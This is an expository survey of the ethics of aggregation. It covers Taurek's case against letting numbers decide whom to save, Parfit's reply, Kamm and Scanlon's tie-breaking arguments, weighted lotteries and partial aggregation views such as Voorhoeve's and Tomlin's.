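# Taurek's "Should the Numbers Count?" and the case against letting extinction-scale numbers decide

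## Taurek's argument of 1977 and Parfit's reply of 1978

In "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977), the philosopher John Taurek asked whether the size of a group is in itself a reason to save it rather than a smaller one. His main example comes from Philippa Foot. Someone owns a supply of a life-saving drug, and six people will die without it. One of them needs the whole supply, while each of the other five needs a fifth. Most people think that, other things being equal, the owner ought to save the five. Taurek thought the owner had no such duty.

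Taurek rejected aggregation, which means adding up the gains or losses of different people and letting the total decide what ought to be done. Utilitarians routinely aggregate. Gustafsson (2021), in *Utilitarianism without Moral Aggregation*, describes the standard utilitarian case for saving the many as an appeal to the greater total of well-being. Aggregation is one way to arrive at scope sensitivity, which means giving an outcome more weight as the number of people affected grows. If losses add up without limit, preventing a catastrophe that would kill billions, or end the human species, may take priority over nearly everything else. If Taurek was right, the number of deaths does not strengthen the case for preventing such a catastrophe.

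Derek Parfit replied in the same journal in 1978 with *Innumerate Ethics*. He restated Taurek's arguments as short series of premises and asked which premise in each series a reader would give up first.

### The friend and the owner

People who think the owner must save the five usually add "other things being equal", and Taurek began by asking what that phrase excludes. Suppose the person who needs the whole supply is David, whom the owner knows and likes, and the five are strangers. Taurek thought the owner could give David the drug without acting wrongly, and he expected many readers to agree. Yet the duty to save the five supposedly rests on the fact that five deaths are worse than one, and the owner's liking for David doesn't change that. The friendship doesn't create a rival duty either, since on this view the owner may save David but doesn't have to. He is acting on a preference, and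 preferences do not normally cancel duties of this size. If the owner had promised the drug to the five by contract, or if he were an army doctor and the five were his country's soldiers, liking someone else better would not release him. Taurek argued that either it is wrong to save David or nobody without special obligations has a duty to save the five.

To persuade those who think the drug's owner would be wrong to save David rather than the five, Taurek imagined that David owned the drug. David may surely keep it. None of the five has a right to it, so the five together have none, and if they took it by force they would be murderers. But if David may put his own life first, Taurek could not see why another owner may not put David's life first too. His general principle was that a third party has no duty to spare one person a loss by letting another suffer one, unless the second person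 would himself have a duty to accept that loss.

Parfit objected to this principle with a case in which we can save either one stranger's life or another stranger's arm. Many people believe that the second stranger, if the choice were his, would be permitted to save his arm. By Taurek's principle, we could then save his arm too and let the first stranger die. Taurek had anticipated this implication and accepted it. Parfit thought hardly anyone else would, because they could easily avoid it by treating the permission as agent-relative, meaning that one person has it because of his own stake in the matter and others do not share it. The man may save *his own* arm, but we have no arm at risk and lose nothing by saving the life. Parfit added that without this distinction we would also be free to relieve one stranger's minor pain and leave another in agony, provided that we would be free to spare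 ourselves a minor pain and leave someone else in agony.

Parfit distinguished two versions of the case of the friend. If David is only an acquaintance, Taurek reasonably asks how a mere preference could cancel a duty to save five lives. Parfit answered that most of us would then rather give up the permission to save David than the duty to save the five. If David is someone we love, his death would be a terrible loss to us, and a duty to strangers may well not require us to bear it. A contract or a military post might still require this, because special obligations can demand more than ordinary ones.

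This seems the most successful part of the reply. It shows that one can grant David his drug and still think a disinterested stranger must save the five, though it does not prove that the numbers count. It also means that anyone who wants to favour a mere acquaintance over five strangers needs another defence. The legal scholar Charles Fried suspected a hidden utilitarian premise, that there is no difference between what duty requires and what goes beyond it. Parfit (1979), in *Correspondence*, replied that he was relying on that difference, since he had appealed to a permission to refuse too great a sacrifice. He also denied that someone who may do neither of two things may therefore do either. If saving Fried's life and saving his umbrella would both take heroism, nobody could blame a bystander for doing neither, but a bystander who saved the umbrella instead of Fried would deserve some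 criticism.

### "Worse for whom?"

The supposed duty to save the five rests on the judgment that their deaths would be worse than David's. Taurek imagined telling David this, and David asking, "Worse for whom?" Each of the five would be worse off if David were saved, David would be worse off if the five were saved, and a bystander who knows none of them loses nothing either way. That leaves the claim that five deaths are worse without being worse for anyone in particular, and Taurek admitted that he could give no satisfactory account of what such claims mean.

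Taurek thought that anyone who calls an outcome worse in itself must hold that people ought to prefer its alternative, and that preferring the worse outcome is a moral failing. Saying that an outcome is worse for a particular person carries no such commitment. David prefers the outcome in which he lives and the five die. Taurek saw no moral failing in that preference, so he refused to call the outcome worse.

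Parfit considered two readings of Taurek's claim and found a problem with each. On the first, no outcome is ever simply worse than another. If the only reason to prevent an outcome (special obligations aside) is that it is worse, we then have no reason to prevent anything, including things that are worse for everybody. On the second, some outcomes are worse than others, but the one in question is not. Taurek's argument then depends on the premise that only a morally deficient person prefers the worse outcome. Parfit saw no reason to believe this, since a decent person can prefer the worse outcome when the better one would mean his own death.

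The first of these replies is weaker than it looks. Parfit pieced its key premise together from two passages in which Taurek discusses the case for saving the larger number, and Taurek could have appealed to another kind of reason, since he says he would help people out of concern for what happens to each of them. The second reply succeeds, but it only removes an argument against calling five deaths worse, without supplying one in favour. Thielmann (2023), in *Taurekian Anti-Aggregationist Axiology*, holds that Taurek meant exactly what he wrote here, that there is no legitimate basis for the judgment, and that the position does not deserve its reputation for eccentricity.

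Even a follower of Taurek will want to say that saving two people is better than saving only one of them. In *The Many, the Few, and the Nature of Value*, Muñoz (2022) argues that Taurek cannot reconcile his comparisons with the transitivity of "better than", the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Muñoz does not think this refutes Taurek's view. It may mean that value has several dimensions, so that losses to different people do not lie on a single scale.

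### Fifty headaches

Taurek's deepest objection is to adding up different people's losses. If a fire threatens six equally valuable objects and he can save either five in one room or one in another, he will save the five, because together they are worth five times as much to him. He does not think of people this way. A broken arm on the *Pietà* matters to those who admire the statue, while a man's lost arm matters because he will miss it. When five people die, each loses his life, but none of them loses more because the other four die too, so no one suffers a loss five times as great.

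Taurek reasoned the same way about pain. Many people having minor headaches does not mean that anyone has a migraine. If a crowd of strangers asked you to bear a severe pain so that each of them could avoid a lesser one, no single member could give you a good reason to agree. Taurek thought it contemptible for them to appeal to their total pain instead. If that total should not persuade you, he could not see why it should persuade a third party.

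Parfit replied that the question is whether many headaches could together be as bad as a migraine, not whether they would be a migraine, which nobody claims. He began with a single person, who might decide that fifty minor headaches would be worse for her than one migraine. If she had all fifty, she would suffer more, so her "sum of suffering" would be greater. If fifty different people had one headache each, and each was about as bad as before, the headaches would involve about as much suffering as before, and "sum of suffering" would have the same meaning. Parfit conceded that such comparisons are rough, but Taurek could not dismiss them as meaningless, because he himself wrote of one person's pain being many times more intense than another's.

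C. S. Lewis had denied, much as Taurek did, that there is any sum of suffering, because no one suffers it. Parfit asked why the sum must be felt by one person but need not be felt at one moment. If it also had to be felt at one moment, he argued, the worst possible suffering might be something that nobody minds, since any pain is tolerable if it is short enough.

Thielmann objects, with some justification, that Parfit passes too quickly from one life to many. If I have all fifty headaches, the total is worse for me, but if fifty people have one each, there is no one person for whom the total is worse. Parfit's example shows that we understand talk of a total, but not that the total matters morally. He recognised this, and suggested that Taurek might really have meant a moral thesis, that harm to one person is just as bad as equal harm to each of any number of people. In a reply to *Innumerate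 Ethics*, published only in 2021, after his death, Taurek maintained the stronger claim that pain and suffering cannot be summed across individuals at all. According to Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, Taurek had similar doubts about collective beauty, skill and talent.

### The coin toss

If the rescuer has no special concern for any of the six, and five deaths are no worse than one, Taurek could find no reason to prefer either group. He suggested flipping a coin to decide which group gets the drug. This gives each of the six an even chance of living, which seemed to him the best way to show equal concern, and he asked who among them could complain. He would also flip a coin to choose between fifty people and one. The toss saves three people on average in the first case and about twenty-five in the second. Choosing the larger group in the second case would save all fifty.

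Taurek says only that he would toss the coin, though many readers have taken him to say that a rescuer *must*. On Muñoz's reading, he permits saving either group outright. Lang and Lawlor (2016), in *Numbers Scepticism, Equal Chances and Pluralism*, likewise conclude that he argues for something weaker than a right to equal chances. Other writers have looked for a compromise. Some would weight the lottery, an option Saunders (2009) defends in *A defence of weighted lotteries in life saving cases*. *Don't Count on Taurek* reports a view on which the numbers start to matter only when the difference between the groups is huge. More recently, Sušnik (2026), in *Counting Years of Life*, proposes considering how many years each person can expect to live.

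Parfit agreed that there is always some reason to toss a coin, since it gives each person a chance. If the choice is between two strangers' lives, he saw no drawback to tossing one. But if one person stands to lose their life and the other an arm, someone may die because of the toss, and Parfit thought this too great a harm to risk for the sake of giving both a chance. He thought the same of the choice between David and the five. David has the bad luck to be on the smaller side, which may even be a kind of natural injustice, but a coin toss can only shift that bad luck to other people. Parfit's closing lines, "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more," claim equal concern for his own side.

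Parfit's famous line falls short as an argument. Muñoz compares the two views to voting rules. Under majority rule, every voter has the same power and the larger side wins. Under a unanimity rule, every voter also has the same power, since anyone can block a decision, but no majority can override a single dissenter. In both systems, two voters could swap places without changing the result. Taurek's view resembles unanimity and Parfit's resembles majority rule, so a commitment to treating people as equals is compatible with either view. This is also a problem for Taurek, who compared a policy of saving the many to one of saving people with high IQs first. Kamm and Scanlon later tried to get from equal treatment to saving the larger number with an argument about how an extra person affects a tie.

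### The Coast Guard captain

Taurek himself raised the case most embarrassing for his view, in which a volcano is erupting on an island. A large crowd waits for rescue at the north end and a few people wait at the south end. The captain of the only evacuation ship, persuaded by Taurek's paper, flips a coin and sails south. Taurek allowed that the captain may have a duty to go north, but he denied that this is because it is worse if more people die.

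He pointed out that the ship belongs to people with equal rights to its use, not to the captain, who should follow a policy that all of them could have accepted in advance. If none of them knows where he will be when the volcano erupts, each does best for himself under a rule of saving the larger number. With six islanders, each equally likely to be the one alone in the south, the rule gives everyone a five in six chance of rescue, against one in two if the captain tosses a coin. They can all agree to the rule without anyone conceding that his life is worth less than the lives of several others.

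But suppose that most of the islanders live in the north, a few have always lived in the south, and everyone knows it. The southerners would be paying for a ship that will never come for them first. They could reasonably hold out for an equal chance, a lower contribution or some other compensation, and Taurek thought it sophistry for the northerners to answer by appealing to the greater good. Parfit agreed that it would be unfair to charge David for a rescue service that will never save him first. But he argued that the charge would be just as unfair if David stood to lose only his umbrella, and no one would toss a coin between an umbrella and five lives. He proposed instead that the five pay David's share. This answers the complaint about payment but doesn't apply to Taurek's final example, in which a ship is sent out of charity to people who have paid nothing.

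Barnett (2024), in *Save the Five*, thinks Taurek conceded a great deal by accepting the rule made in advance. Imagine that a die has already settled which of six people will be alone on the smaller of two islands, and that the rescuer must send the ship before anyone knows the result. Barnett treats this as six decisions, one for each person. The rescuer can arrange that she lives only if her number came up, a chance of one in six, or only if it did not, a chance of five in six. Since none of these choices affects anybody else, it is hard to defend giving someone the lower chance. Yet a rescuer who picks the higher chance all six times has in effect sent the ship to the five. This reasoning does not assume that five deaths are worse than one. A follower of Taurek can accept it and reply that the case changes once people know where they are, as they do on the divided island. Barnett argues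 that this reply fails for rescues of strangers, including the drug case.

### Urgency and badness

Taurek does not hold that the greatest loss must always come first, although his comparing one person's loss with that of any other single person can suggest that he does. He would permit a rescuer to save one stranger's arm and let another stranger die. In his example of a crowd whose members would each suffer a lesser pain than yours, he says outright that he is not arguing that your pain must be spared because it is greater. He argues there only that the lesser pains do not add up.

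Parfit noticed that Taurek stopped short, but he also saw how the example might persuade people. Many people think we should save one person from a great harm before saving any number of others from much smaller ones. If they are right, their view needs explaining. Taurek could explain it by saying that harms to different people cannot be added together, but Parfit looked for a better explanation.

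Parfit considered whether we might be giving priority to whoever would be worst off. He tested this by asking whether we should save one person with arthritis from going blind or any number of blind people from getting arthritis. Someone who hesitates here cares about who would be worst off, not just about the size of the harm we can prevent. He then described a case in which that concern favors neither choice. Yesterday many people were in agony, while another person, Z, had minor pain. Today we can spare Z a day of agony or spare each of the many a day of minor pain. If we help Z, each of the many will have had one day of agony and one of minor pain. If we help the many, the same will be true of Z. Those we don't help will be equally badly off over the two days either way, so anyone who would still help Z, however many the others are, must have some other reason.

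The explanation cannot be that helping Z prevents more suffering. Z would prefer the day of agony to a thousand of the minor pains, so the agony is not infinitely worse than they are, and some number of minor pains must contain more suffering in all. Parfit also supposed that each minor pain is a small evil, so we cannot dismiss these pains as too slight to matter morally. A consequentialist, who thinks that we ought always to bring about the best outcome, may then be left with only Taurek's explanation, which implies that a million people's suffering may be no worse than one person's.

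Parfit's alternative was to drop consequentialism at this point. "The urgency of moral claims does not always correspond to the badness of outcomes," he wrote, where a claim is a person's moral call on help. A great many minor pains may be a worse outcome than Z's agony, yet Z's claim may still be more urgent. Someone who accepts this can deny that many tiny harms together outweigh a terrible one and still let numbers count when the harms are equal, so that a million people facing death outweigh one. Parfit presented this as a possibility and asked his readers which alternative they found more plausible. He did not explain in general what makes a claim urgent, or how much smaller a harm has to be before it stops counting against a greater one.

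## Kamm and Scanlon on saving the larger group without adding up losses

Parfit let numbers count when the losses are equal, but Taurek had denied that equal losses to different people add up to anything. Suppose a rescuer can save either A or both B and C, all strangers with equally much to lose. Frances Kamm, in *Morality, Mortality* (1993), and T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), thought the rescuer must save B and C. But they did not want moral decisions to rest simply on adding up losses, because enough headaches would then outweigh a life. So they tried to show, without adding the claims together, that two equal claims defeat one.

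### Contractualism and pairwise comparison

Scanlon's moral theory is contractualism, on which an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. According to *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, an essay by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares charitable causes, the theory is distinctive in its order of explanation. Scanlon thinks an act is wrong because we cannot justify it to others, whereas a utilitarian would say we cannot justify it because it is wrong on other grounds.

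Under Scanlon's contractualism, people can reject a principle only for personal reasons, which concern an individual's own well-being, claims or status. Five people cannot pool their objections into one stronger objection, and nobody can object merely that the world would contain more suffering. In Scanlon's best-known example, a technician called Jones is getting very painful electric shocks from the equipment broadcasting the World Cup final, and rescuing him would interrupt the match for millions of viewers. Contractualists use pairwise comparison, weighing Jones's claim against one viewer's claim at a time and never against the viewers' total. Jones has the stronger claim every time, so we must rescue him.

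The same method seems to give Taurek's answer about A, B and C. A's claim ties with B's and with C's, so nobody has a stronger claim than anyone else. But Zhang (2024) argues in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* that contractualism limits only the objections people can raise to a rule, not what the rule can require of a rescuer. A contractualist could therefore accept a rule that counts numbers if B had a good objection, on her own behalf, to a rule that ignores them. She could object to unfair or disrespectful treatment, not just to the size of her loss.

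### Kamm's Aggregation Argument

One of Kamm's arguments makes no use of contractualism. It compares outcomes:

1. It is worse if B and C die than if B alone dies.
2. B's death and A's death are equally bad, so we can exchange one for the other without any moral difference.
3. Therefore, it is worse if B and C die than if A alone dies.

Taurek has good reason to accept that B and C's deaths are worse than B's alone, since C's death makes things worse for C and better for nobody. Impartiality seems to let us substitute A's death for B's in that comparison. It follows that B and C's deaths are worse than A's, just as Helen must be taller than Gina if she is taller than Fred and Fred and Gina are the same height. Kamm reaches this conclusion without adding B's loss to C's.

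Iwao Hirose defended the argument for this reason, using a version that compares saving A, saving only B, and saving both B and C. Brooks (2002), in *Saving the Greatest Number*, objected that if B and C are in the same boat, nobody can save only B, so that option cannot help us choose between the other two. This is not a strong objection to a claim about which outcome is worse, because an outcome can help us compare two others even if nobody can bring it about.

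Muñoz thinks Taurek should instead refuse to substitute one death for the other, since losses to different people need not lie on a single scale. The two deaths may be "on a par", meaning that neither is worse but they are bad in different ways, and so may compare differently with a third outcome. Adding C's death to B's is a sheer loss, but replacing A's death with the deaths of B and C is a trade-off, because A now lives.

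Kamm herself has described different people's lives as on a par, so Muñoz did not invent the idea to defend Taurek. She points out that parity sometimes works just like equality. For example, saving one stranger's finger is on a par with saving another's, and saving a third stranger's life is better than either. But this helps her only if the difference between two deaths and one is also large enough to outweigh the differences between people, which Taurek would deny.

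The argument may also prove more than Kamm wanted. Gustafsson, who discusses it as the "Argument for Best Outcomes", extends it to support any utilitarian evaluation without adding up different people's well-being. If he is right, many headaches can still outweigh a life even when no one adds them up. Scanlon also could not simply borrow the argument, because it concludes that one outcome is worse than another, and he does not let anyone reject a principle on that ground alone.

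### The tie-breaking argument

Scanlon needed an objection that one person could raise on her own behalf. If only A is in danger, the rescuer must save A. If B is in danger too and the rescuer can save only one of them, B's claim balances A's and the rescuer may save either. Now suppose C is with B, and the rescuer may still save either side. C can complain that the rescuer is deciding exactly as he would if she were not there. A's claim has made a difference, because without A the rescuer would have had to save B and C, and B's has made a difference by balancing A's. Scanlon concluded that C's claim must at least be able to break the tie. Kamm argued similarly that we should balance each person on one side against one person on the other, and let those left over in the larger group count in deciding which group to save.

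Otsuka (2000), in *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one*, replied that this brings in the combined claims of a group after all. C's claim alone would only tie with A's, just as B's does. It breaks the tie only because B's claim is already being counted against A's, so C is appealing to the difference that she and B make together. Brooks agrees, but he does not think this makes Scanlon a consequentialist, since the argument still starts from objections that individuals could raise.

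Rahul Kumar defended Scanlon by denying that B and C have any combined claim. On his account, the claims of A and B cancel each other out, C's claim decides the case, and B is lucky to be in C's boat. Doggett (2009), in *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon’s Arguments Against Taurek*, finds this very odd. When only A and B are in danger, their claims cannot cancel out completely, because the rescuer would then be free to save nobody. C's arrival would therefore have to remove the reason to save B, and it is hard to see how it could.

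Doggett also denies that Taurek ignores C. On Taurek's view, a rescuer who saves B must also save C, and if B were absent, C's claim alone would be enough to permit leaving A. C's arrival does not change which boat the rescuer may go to, but on Scanlon's view neither would the arrival of a fourth person who joined B and C, because the rescuer already had to go to their boat. Scanlon could say that C makes the wrong sort of difference on Taurek's view. Doggett answers that this just repeats the claim that we must save the larger group, and he seems right. The complaint "you decided as if I were not there" sounds powerful partly because it is vague about what difference C's presence ought to make.

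A simpler defence would be to admit that the reasons to save B and C combine. Doggett tests this with a case in which Fred and George will both die without a medicine, and there is only enough to save one. George needs slightly less of it, so if we save him, we can use the rest to save Helga's finger. If reasons combine, we seem to have to save George, yet Doggett and Kamm both think we may save Fred. Kamm thinks this is because it would be disrespectful to deny Fred his chance of living for so small a benefit. Doggett asks how large Helga's loss would have to be before it counted, and why.

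Muñoz agrees that Taurek's view does not let an added person break every tie, but he denies that this makes it less egalitarian. He likens the view to a unanimity rule, which gives voters equal power even though one changed vote may not break a tie. The same is true of a two-thirds majority rule: if two people favour one option and three favour another, neither option wins, and neither would win if one of the three changed sides. The premise that one person's claim must be able to break a tie therefore goes beyond equality, and Taurek can reject it. Muñoz still finds the premise plausible, and he calls Taurek's view "extreme, bordering on incredible". He suspects that no argument from neutral premises will settle whether numbers should count.

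A further problem, as Zhang points out, is that B's tie-breaking complaint is no stronger when she is one of a billion people than when she is one of two. Zhang proposes a different complaint. A rescuer who saves A treats A's life as important enough to justify letting two people die. B's life is equally important, and saving her would mean letting only one person die, so the rescuer has a stronger reason to save B than to save A. If he saves A anyway, B can object that he undervalues her life. The more people he lets die with her, the stronger her objection becomes.

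B can make this objection on her own behalf, and it gives contractualism the scope sensitivity that the tie-breaker lacks. But it assumes that two deaths are worse than one, which, as Muñoz notes, Taurek would deny. The objection is more useful to someone who accepts that assumption but doubts that a worse total is enough to make an act wrong.

### Three pills

Another objection to Taurek is that people who refuse to count numbers cannot choose consistently. In *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number* (2004), Otsuka imagined four people who have lost the use of all their limbs and a rescuer who has three pills. For each of the first three people, one pill restores both arms and further pills do nothing. The fourth person regains the use of one limb with each pill.

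| Option | First three people | Fourth person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All three regain two limbs each | Regains none |
| 2 | Two of them regain two limbs each | Regains one limb |
| 3 | One of them regains two limbs | Regains two limbs |
| 4 | None of them regains any | Regains three limbs |

Suppose the rescuer always favours the larger individual benefit and never adds up benefits to different people. He will prefer option 1 to option 2, because they differ only in whether one pill restores two limbs to one person or one limb to another. He will prefer 2 to 3 and 3 to 4 for the same reason. But he will also prefer 4 to 1, because three limbs for one person is a larger benefit than two for anyone else, and he ignores how many people would regain two. He will therefore prefer some other option to whichever one he chooses.

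Kirsten Meyer replied that the strength of a claim depends on how badly off someone is before we help, provided the help would do them significant good. All four people in Otsuka's case are equally paralysed, so on this view none has a stronger claim and the cycle does not begin. In *Don't Count on Taurek* (2014), Yishai Cohen answered with a case in which two people are falling into volcanoes. They were equally well off beforehand and both face serious suffering, but one would suffer far more, and Cohen thinks we should clearly save that one. He then rebuilt Otsuka's cycle using only significant differences between serious harms.

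Cohen also directed the argument at Taurek alone. Someone who thinks that numbers should affect people's chances of rescue can give everyone a chance of getting the pills, rather than preferring option 4 to option 1. Cohen said that his version relies on no notion that Taurek explicitly rejects, but this is doubtful. His version requires us to prevent the significantly greater of two serious harms, whereas Taurek accepted that we may save one stranger's arm and let another stranger die. That permission lets Taurek avoid the cycle, though few others would accept it.

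The cycle is more troubling for people who rely on pairwise comparison and reject all aggregation. Otsuka warned that Scanlon would face it too if he refused to let several serious losses outweigh one that is somewhat greater. Otsuka conceded that common-sense views that count numbers may also lead to cycles.

### Weighted lotteries

Someone can accept that each person's presence should make a difference without accepting that the rescuer must save the larger group. Jens Timmermann, among others, favours a weighted lottery, in which each group's chance of rescue is proportional to its size, so each person who joins a group improves its chances. If the choice is between saving five people and saving one, the rescuer could give each of the six a number, roll a die, and save the person whose number comes up along with anyone else in the same group.

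Cohen says that a supporter of the lottery may want to respect both the value of saving more people and each person's own claim to help. Saving the larger group outright gives the person on the other side no chance, while a coin toss gives both groups the same chance whatever their size. Lawlor (2006), in *Taurek, numbers and probabilities*, likewise argues that numbers and equal chances both matter, so we need not always save the larger group or always toss a coin.

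The three rules differ greatly in how many deaths we should expect. If we can save either five people or one, a coin toss gives an even chance of one death or five, so the expected number of deaths is 3. A weighted lottery has a five in six chance of saving the five, so the expected number is 5/6 × 1 + 1/6 × 5, or about 1.67.

| Rule | Expected deaths, five against one | Expected deaths, a million against one |
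|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 3 | About 500,000 |
| Hold a weighted lottery | About 1.67 | About 2 |
| Save the larger group | 1 | 1 |

When the choice is between saving *n* people and saving one, the lottery's expected number of deaths is 2*n*/(*n* + 1), which is always less than 2. On average, then, it leads to less than one more death than always saving the larger group, however large that group is. But with a million against one, the lone person has only one chance in 1,000,001 of rescue, and if he wins, a million people die. Such a small chance seems to do little to honour his claim.

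Scanlon objected instead that once the rescuer has weighed A's claim and found a stronger reason to save B and C, he has treated A fairly and has no reason to "reshuffle the moral deck" by holding a lottery. Zhang adds that nobody would hold a lottery between saving one person's life and another's arm after concluding that there is more reason to save the life. These replies work only if we have already shown that there is more reason to save B and C. The tie-breaking argument does not show this, because C's presence also makes a difference in a weighted lottery.

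### Scanlon's doubts and Parfit's advice

In a 2002 reply to critics, which Zhang quotes, Scanlon wrote that he had been under no illusion that he had solved the problem of numbers, and that this part of his book had seemed to him the least satisfactory. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) says that his two contributions to the idea of justifying our actions to others "may well have been mistakes". One was developing a specific moral theory from that idea, so his doubt now extends well beyond the question of numbers.

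Parfit wanted to keep contractualism but allow more kinds of objection. *Justifiability to each person* (Parfit, 2003) argued that if people can object only as single individuals, contractualists may have to give everyone an equal chance of rescue and so save fewer lives. The posthumous *Improving Scanlon's contractualism* (Parfit, 2021) proposed removing this restriction, along with the ban on appealing to how good or bad outcomes are impersonally. B and C could then object together, or say that two deaths are worse than one, without needing the tie-breaking argument. But the millions of people watching the World Cup could also object together, so a contractualist who follows Parfit's advice needs another reason to rescue Jones.

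## Unequal harms and uncertain harms: partial aggregation and its critics

Under pairwise comparison, we should rescue Jones from the transmitter room however many viewers miss part of the match, but we should also save one person from death rather than a million from paralysis, because death is worse. Few people can accept the second conclusion, and Scanlon did not. In a passage quoted in Tomlin's *On Limited Aggregation* (2017), he proposed that the number of people facing a lesser harm should count against a greater one if the lesser harm is serious enough to be "relevant" to it. Paralysis is relevant to death, but missing some football is not relevant to severe pain, so the number of viewers makes no difference.

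Views of this kind are partially aggregative, meaning that we may add different people's claims together only if each is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. This leaves open how Scanlon could fit such a view into contractualism, which forbids people to pool their objections.

### Sore throats and arms

Kamm reached a similar view by thinking about sore throats. She would not let a sore throat break a tie between two lives, just as she would not let Helga's finger decide between saving Fred and saving George. She thinks such a small benefit is irrelevant when a life is at stake. She adds that a million sore throats cannot outweigh a life either. Each of us has a duty to put up with a sore throat to save somebody's life, so none of the million could insist on her own cure.

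It is less clear how large a loss must be before many such losses can together outweigh a death. Kamm has suggested that the loss of many arms might do so, because nobody has to give up an arm to save a stranger. Yet she has also denied that curing even 10,000 people of paraplegia could take priority over saving one life. Alex Voorhoeve, in *Why sore throats don’t aggregate against a life, but arms do*, objects that her argument about sore throats does not support this second judgment, since anyone may save herself from lifelong paraplegia rather than save a stranger. A health service that let 10,000 people become paraplegic to prevent one death would surely be making a serious mistake.

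### Voorhoeve's rule

Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, defended a rule called Aggregate Relevant Claims. In a choice between two groups, it works like this:

1. Measure each person's claim. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain from our help, and the worse off she would be without it.
2. Find the strongest competing claim.
3. Discard any claim too weak to be relevant to it.
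4. Add up the remaining claims on each side, giving stronger claims more weight.
5. Help the side with the larger sum.

Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, compares one person facing death with ten facing quadriplegia. Quadriplegia is close enough to death to be relevant, so all ten claims count. If each is a fifth as strong as the claim to life, together they are twice as strong, and we should help the ten. If the ten had headaches instead, their claims would be too weak to be relevant and would not count, even if there were ten billion of them.

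Many people share this pair of judgments. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, reports an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and subscribers to a philosophy mailing list. About 64 per cent would let enough cases of paraplegia, but no number of headaches, outweigh a death. 31 per cent would always prevent the death, and 4 per cent would let enough cases of either harm outweigh it. Voorhoeve admits that the sample is not representative.

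The rule still needs an account of relevance that does more than fit these intuitions. Voorhoeve bases one on the limits to how far people may favour themselves. Someone about to become paraplegic who can use her own resources to cure either herself or a dying stranger may put herself first, though it would be admirable to save him. Her claim is therefore relevant to his. Someone with a headache must not cure it and let the stranger die, so a headache is irrelevant to a death. If we put ourselves in each person's place in turn, with as much self-concern as morality permits, we find a real conflict between the paraplegia and the death, but everyone agrees that the dying person comes before the one with the headache.

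Voorhoeve uses a person's permission to favour himself only to settle whether we may add arms together. He does not let a third party save one stranger's arm rather than another's life. This distinguishes his view from the mistake Parfit found in Taurek, of turning one person's permission into a permission for everyone, though the two may look alike. It also counts against a similar complaint by Schönherr (2017), in *Still Lives for Headaches*, that someone about to lose an arm can see that a third party has no special reason to care about that arm.

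Another of Schönherr's objections is harder to answer. Perhaps I may not cure my headache and let you die, but it doesn't follow that my headache should count for nothing. I might give it a tiny weight by tossing a coin heavily biased in your favour. A defender of the rule can reply that nobody may gamble with a stranger's life to cure a headache. Yet people do so whenever they drive to the chemist for aspirin, since every car journey carries a tiny risk of killing someone.

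### From deaths to headaches in small steps

Norcross, in *Comparing Harms* (1997), argued that enough headaches outweigh a life. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare set out the reasoning as a chain. Some number of severe mutilations is worse than one death, some much larger number of slightly lesser mutilations is worse than that, and so on down to sprained ankles and then headaches. If "worse than" is transitive, some vast number of headaches is worse than a death.

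John Broome noticed a gap in one version of this argument, which is that an endless series of ever worse harms might approach a limit without reaching death. Schönherr fills the gap with a finite list of harms, which runs from death through serious migraines seven days a week, then six, then five, down to one barely noticeable headache. It seems worse for ten people to have migraines six days a week than for one person to have them every day, and the other steps seem just as plausible.

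Anyone who rejects the conclusion about badness has to find a break in the list. Dale Dorsey put the break at the point where a harm stops interfering with the projects that shape a person's life. Schönherr answers with the case of Bob, whose headaches from playing the trombone force him to take up the flute instead. It is hard to believe that Bob's harm is worse than everyone on Earth having headaches that fall just short of interfering with their projects.

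Partial aggregation does better as a view about what we ought to do. Its supporters can use Parfit's distinction between urgency and badness to grant that enough headaches are worse than a death but deny that we ought to prevent them first. Norcross's argument would then need a chain of judgments about whom to help, which need not be transitive. Tomlin gives an example that even a utilitarian should accept. Other people would be happiest if A got some benefit, less happy if B did, and least happy if C did, but C would be miserable about losing to A in particular. We should then choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

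A drawback of this reply is that adding a new option can change our choice between two old ones. Suppose we can help ten people facing severe impairment or 100 facing mild impairment, and the 100 have the greater combined claim. If we could also choose to save a dying person, the mild impairments would become irrelevant. We should then help the ten instead, even though we were never going to save the dying person. Kamm and Voorhoeve explain the switch by saying that it would be disrespectful to let someone die for the sake of mild impairments, but not for the sake of severe ones. Tomlin finds this convincing, and it at least makes sense of the switch.

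### Groups with mixed claims

Tomlin's own objections concern groups whose members face different harms. The "strongest competing claim" in Voorhoeve's rule could mean the strongest claim on the other side, or the strongest claim anyone has. To show that both readings cause problems, Tomlin assumes that ten severe impairments outweigh one death and ten mild impairments outweigh one severe impairment, but that mild impairments are irrelevant when weighed against a death.

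Suppose a claim counts only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest claim on the other side. We can save one dying person or ten people facing severe impairment, and the ten narrowly win. Then one person facing mild impairment joins the dying person, and a billion people facing mild impairment join the ten. The billion's claims don't count because they compete with a death, but the lone newcomer's claim does, because the strongest claim against it is a severe impairment. Her claim may tip the balance. If it does, we should abandon the ten and the billion to help two people, although her claim is no stronger than that of anyone in the billion.

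If we instead use the strongest claim anyone has, a different problem arises. Suppose a lifeboat is heading for 100 people facing mild impairment rather than ten facing severe impairment. The crew then learn that a dying person is with the 100. His presence makes the mild impairments irrelevant, so he alone counts on that side, and the ten outweigh him. The crew must turn the boat around because the people they were about to rescue include someone in greater need. Tomlin gave up the view because of these cases, and fears that no reading of it avoids both kinds of result.

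One promising repair, a version of which Victor Tadros has developed, is to match claims in stages. We check whether there are enough relevant claims on the other side to balance the strongest claim. If there are, we set those claims aside and compare what is left. In the lifeboat case, the ten severe impairments roughly balance the death, so the 100 mild impairments are decisive and the boat keeps going. In the earlier case, the ten again balance the death, and the billion easily outweigh the lone newcomer. Tomlin worries that we could often match claims in several ways with different results, and that one mild headache might decide whether thousands of people live.

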